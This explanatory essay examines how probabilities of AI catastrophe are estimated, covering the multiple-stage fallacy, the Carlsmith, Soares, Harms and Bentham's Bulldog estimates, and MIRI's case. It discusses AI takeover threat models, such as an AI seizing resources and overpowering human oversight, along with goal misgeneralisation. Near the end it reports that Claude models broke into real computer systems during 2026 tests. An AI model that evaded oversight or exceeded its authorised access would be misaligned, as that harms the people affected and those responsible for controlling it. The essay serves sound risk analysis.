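Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Carlsmith had made this mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* premises will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them. Soares put the six premises at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. His numbers for Carlsmith's three-premise version gave 77%, which he thought was probably still too low.

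The resemblance to 1 in 2ⁿ is weak evidence against Carlsmith's estimate. His three-premise version also gave about 5%, whereas someone whose probability for each premise drifted towards 50% would have got a much higher answer with fewer premises. But he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. For predictions like that, multiplying the probabilities of the stages is the right method, and refusing to do it would make the event look too likely. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point, and one reported that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke predictions into stages.

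Multiplying the probabilities of each stage gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. In an invented example, a disaster requires three failures, and there is a 20% chance that the people in charge are incompetent. Each failure is 95% likely if they are incompetent and 30% likely if they aren't. An observer who doesn't know whether they are competent would give each failure a 43% chance and might multiply these to get 8%. But the first failure is evidence of incompetence, so it raises the chance of the second to 59%, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 76%. The correct product is 19%. The observer's second and third estimates were too low, and writing out the stages gives a critic a chance to find the mistake.

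Splitting an estimate into stages also shows where two people disagree. Dividing each overall estimate by the probability that such systems become possible gives the probability of catastrophe if they do, which is 8% for Carlsmith's original numbers and 90% for Soares's three-premise numbers. Their different forecasts of AI progress therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that people can make the opposite mistake by listing many separate routes to a disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total chance of about 40%, but if each chance is really 1%, the total is under 10%. A reader might find either 5% or 1% plausible for a single route.

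### A five-stage estimate

A more recent dispute involves the same problem. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every field. He estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone or take control from humanity. He reached this figure by listing five ways that people might escape:

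| Way of escaping | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe enough | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier ones had failed.

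In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), MIRI researcher Max Harms objected that the blogger had counted some evidence twice. For example, the blogger cited reinforcement learning, a standard training technique, as one reason to expect more sophisticated methods to work, but at that stage he was supposed to assume that ordinary training with it had already failed. If that failure lowers the better methods' chance of success from 70% to 30%, the overall estimate rises from 2.6% to 6%.

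Harms also split the fourth way of escaping into steps. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the blogger's remark that five steps with an 80% chance each will all happen only about one time in three. Splitting survival into steps makes it look less likely, by the same method that had made catastrophe look unlikely. Readers have to examine the individual probabilities to judge whether Harms or the blogger is closer to the truth.

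### Catastrophe as the default

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls human extinction the "default outcome" if governments don't halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders would put the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. They argue that AI won't stop improving at human level, that an AI able to complete long and difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently, and that today's training methods won't give it the goals its developers intend. They add that an AI with other goals, whatever they were, would have reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering.

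MIRI expects that a safe design is possible in principle and that governments could still prevent the catastrophe. Its argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone or have humanlike desires. Soares adds that, for the argument to hold, the problem of making AI safe doesn't have to be harder than any technical problem people have solved before, only too hard to finish in the time available. Harms agrees that the book's core argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI goes from human ability to far beyond it.

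Barrett and colleagues restated the book's argument as four claims, all of which must be true: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, it won't be aligned with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. If each claim has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 66% chance. For the conclusion to be more than 90% likely, the four claims would need to average more than 97%. Barrett and colleagues suspect it would be hard to dismiss every significant reason to doubt these claims.

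The argument depends heavily on the premise that trained goals generalise poorly, meaning that an AI that behaves well in training will pursue something else in new circumstances. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to nourishing meals and now leads them to junk food. Experiments with AI also provide direct evidence. In one, using the video game CoinRun, an AI learned to run to the end of each level, where the coin had always been in training, and kept doing so when researchers moved the coin. Barrett and colleagues cite such results but note that they come from narrow systems and that people dispute whether they apply to language models.

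The conclusion also depends heavily on the premise that developers get no second try. Suppose, generously, that they have a 60% chance of making a superintelligence safe. If a failure kills everyone, the risk is 40%. If they could survive two failures, and each of their three attempts had the same independent chance of success, the risk would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. More attempts would help less if all of them relied on a method that couldn't work.

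*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* asks readers to imagine that they have to build a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, have never heard of brakes or steering, and will die if they get it wrong. The post concedes that there is no obvious reason why they would die, but supposes it for the sake of the analogy. Real engineers learned from broken machines, so the comparison supports alarm about AI only if there is separate evidence that the first serious failure would be fatal.

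### Good enough goals and second chances

One reply to MIRI is that an AI's goals don't have to be perfect. In the discussion of Harms's post, a commenter argued that an AI would need a detailed grasp of human values to build a utopia unsupervised, but a much less detailed one to avoid killing everyone. So even if developers can't meet the first standard, they may still meet the second.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that developers might one day have to trust AI systems with far more freedom than the systems had in training. But it argues that it is at least plausible that a habit of following instructions, trained with today's methods, would carry over. It also notes that people still want children despite having invented birth control, so evolution didn't fail completely. If this is right, near-certainty of catastrophe is unjustified. But "at least plausible"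 is compatible with a risk of 30% or 50%, so this reply alone can't support a low estimate.

Bentham's Bulldog pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can anticipate new circumstances and train for them. Harms agreed that this is an important difference and a reason for some hope. But he doesn't see AI companies doing this carefully enough, and he doubts they could foresee technologies nobody has invented.

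Carlsmith disputed the premise that there is no second try. He thought it misleading to imagine a "big red deploy button" that someone presses with almost no idea what will happen. He expected developers to release systems gradually, learn from failures and withdraw systems that misbehaved. Soares replied that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so large warnings would be rare. He also expected people to waste any warnings they got, and noted that COVID-19 hadn't led to a worldwide ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island.

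Some critics want more evidence of any kind. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares offer little empirical support. They have an interest in the question because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenged theorems that others have used to argue that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If those theorems fail, people who expect AI to seek power need other support, such as the everyday observation that resources help with most goals.

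Harms himself says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making an error, because nobody should become that confident from one short book on a controversial subject. He attributes the authors' confidence to years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. A reader without that experience can treat their confidence as expert testimony, but other experts who also know of no solution are much less pessimistic.

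### How doubt changes an estimate

Both sides of this debate accuse each other of overconfidence. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 99% risk and an optimist's implies 1%. Each admits a 20% chance that their argument is wrong, and each would put the risk at 30% in that case. By the total-probability formula, the pessimist's estimate falls to 85% and the optimist's rises to 6.8%.

These results depend on the fallback figure of 30%. A pessimist who thinks disaster is the default might put the risk at 90% even if the argument is wrong, which gives an overall estimate of 97%. An optimist who thinks safety is the default might use a fallback of 2%, which gives 1.2%. Both admit the same amount of doubt, and it hardly changes either estimate. They disagree mainly about what to expect when they don't trust their own reasoning.

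Bensinger argues for a pessimistic default in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). In his view, complex software usually goes wrong in ways its developers didn't expect, unpleasant surprises are far more common than pleasant ones, and developers have rarely made new software secure on schedule. Others start from the record of technologies that companies developed for profit, most of which turned out to be safe enough. AI is both complex software and a commercial technology, so anyone who cites one of these records has to explain why it is the better guide.

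Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's objection to people who "milk their uncertainty to expect good outcomes". Someone who buys a lottery ticket can't claim a 50% chance of winning just because there are two possible results. *The Problem* similarly warns against assuming that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones simply because nobody knows the details. It argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people.

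But the risk depends on how common dangerous goals are among those that training is likely to produce, not among all possible goals, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Shlegeris made a similar argument about dangerous models in general. Bensinger does argue that current methods produce something closer to a random plan than to a humanlike mind, but that is a claim about generalisation and needs its own evidence. A pessimistic default that assumes this claim can't also count as independent support for it.

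The effect of uncertainty on an estimate also depends on what someone is uncertain about. Engineers who don't understand how an AI works are less likely to make it safe, so their ignorance increases the risk. But a reader's doubt about the argument that the AI will be dangerous should usually lower a very high estimate. Both kinds of uncertainty can be present at once, and "nobody knows" could refer to either.

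### Applying the same test to both sides

A fair comparison requires estimates of the same event. Carlsmith's figure covers the period up to 2070, while Bentham's Bulldog considers the indefinite future. MIRI's figure of over 90% assumes that governments don't intervene aggressively, but Bentham's Bulldog counts a global ban as one way people might avoid catastrophe. If we assume that someone builds superintelligence and nobody shuts it down, his remaining numbers imply a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is nearly three times his overall estimate but still far below MIRI's.

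Each side should also list the conditions that would have to hold for its preferred conclusion to be false. Soares illustrated this with a case in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make survival 22.5% likely. Soares didn't endorse those numbers, but he argued that a person who gets a 5% risk from a list of steps to catastrophe should be able to reconcile that estimate with the one from a list of steps to survival.

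Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted its premise that all three conditions are necessary. If humanity would still survive 30% of the time when at least one condition is missing, the chance of survival doubles to about 46%. Treating all three as necessary is the pessimist's version of the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, since it overlooks other routes to survival.

Both sides then need evidence for their most important premises. Optimists who rely on ordinary training need reasons to think it will still work on systems far more capable than the people training them. Pessimists who argue there will be no second try need reasons to think serious failures won't first appear in systems too weak to do permanent harm.

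The same event may be evidence about both generalisation and second chances. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. This supports the pessimists on generalisation, because training hadn't reliably prevented harmful behaviour. But Anthropic survived the failures and could study them, which supports the optimists on second chances, at least for models of that ability. Anyone who cites the incidents for only one of these points leaves out evidence about the other.
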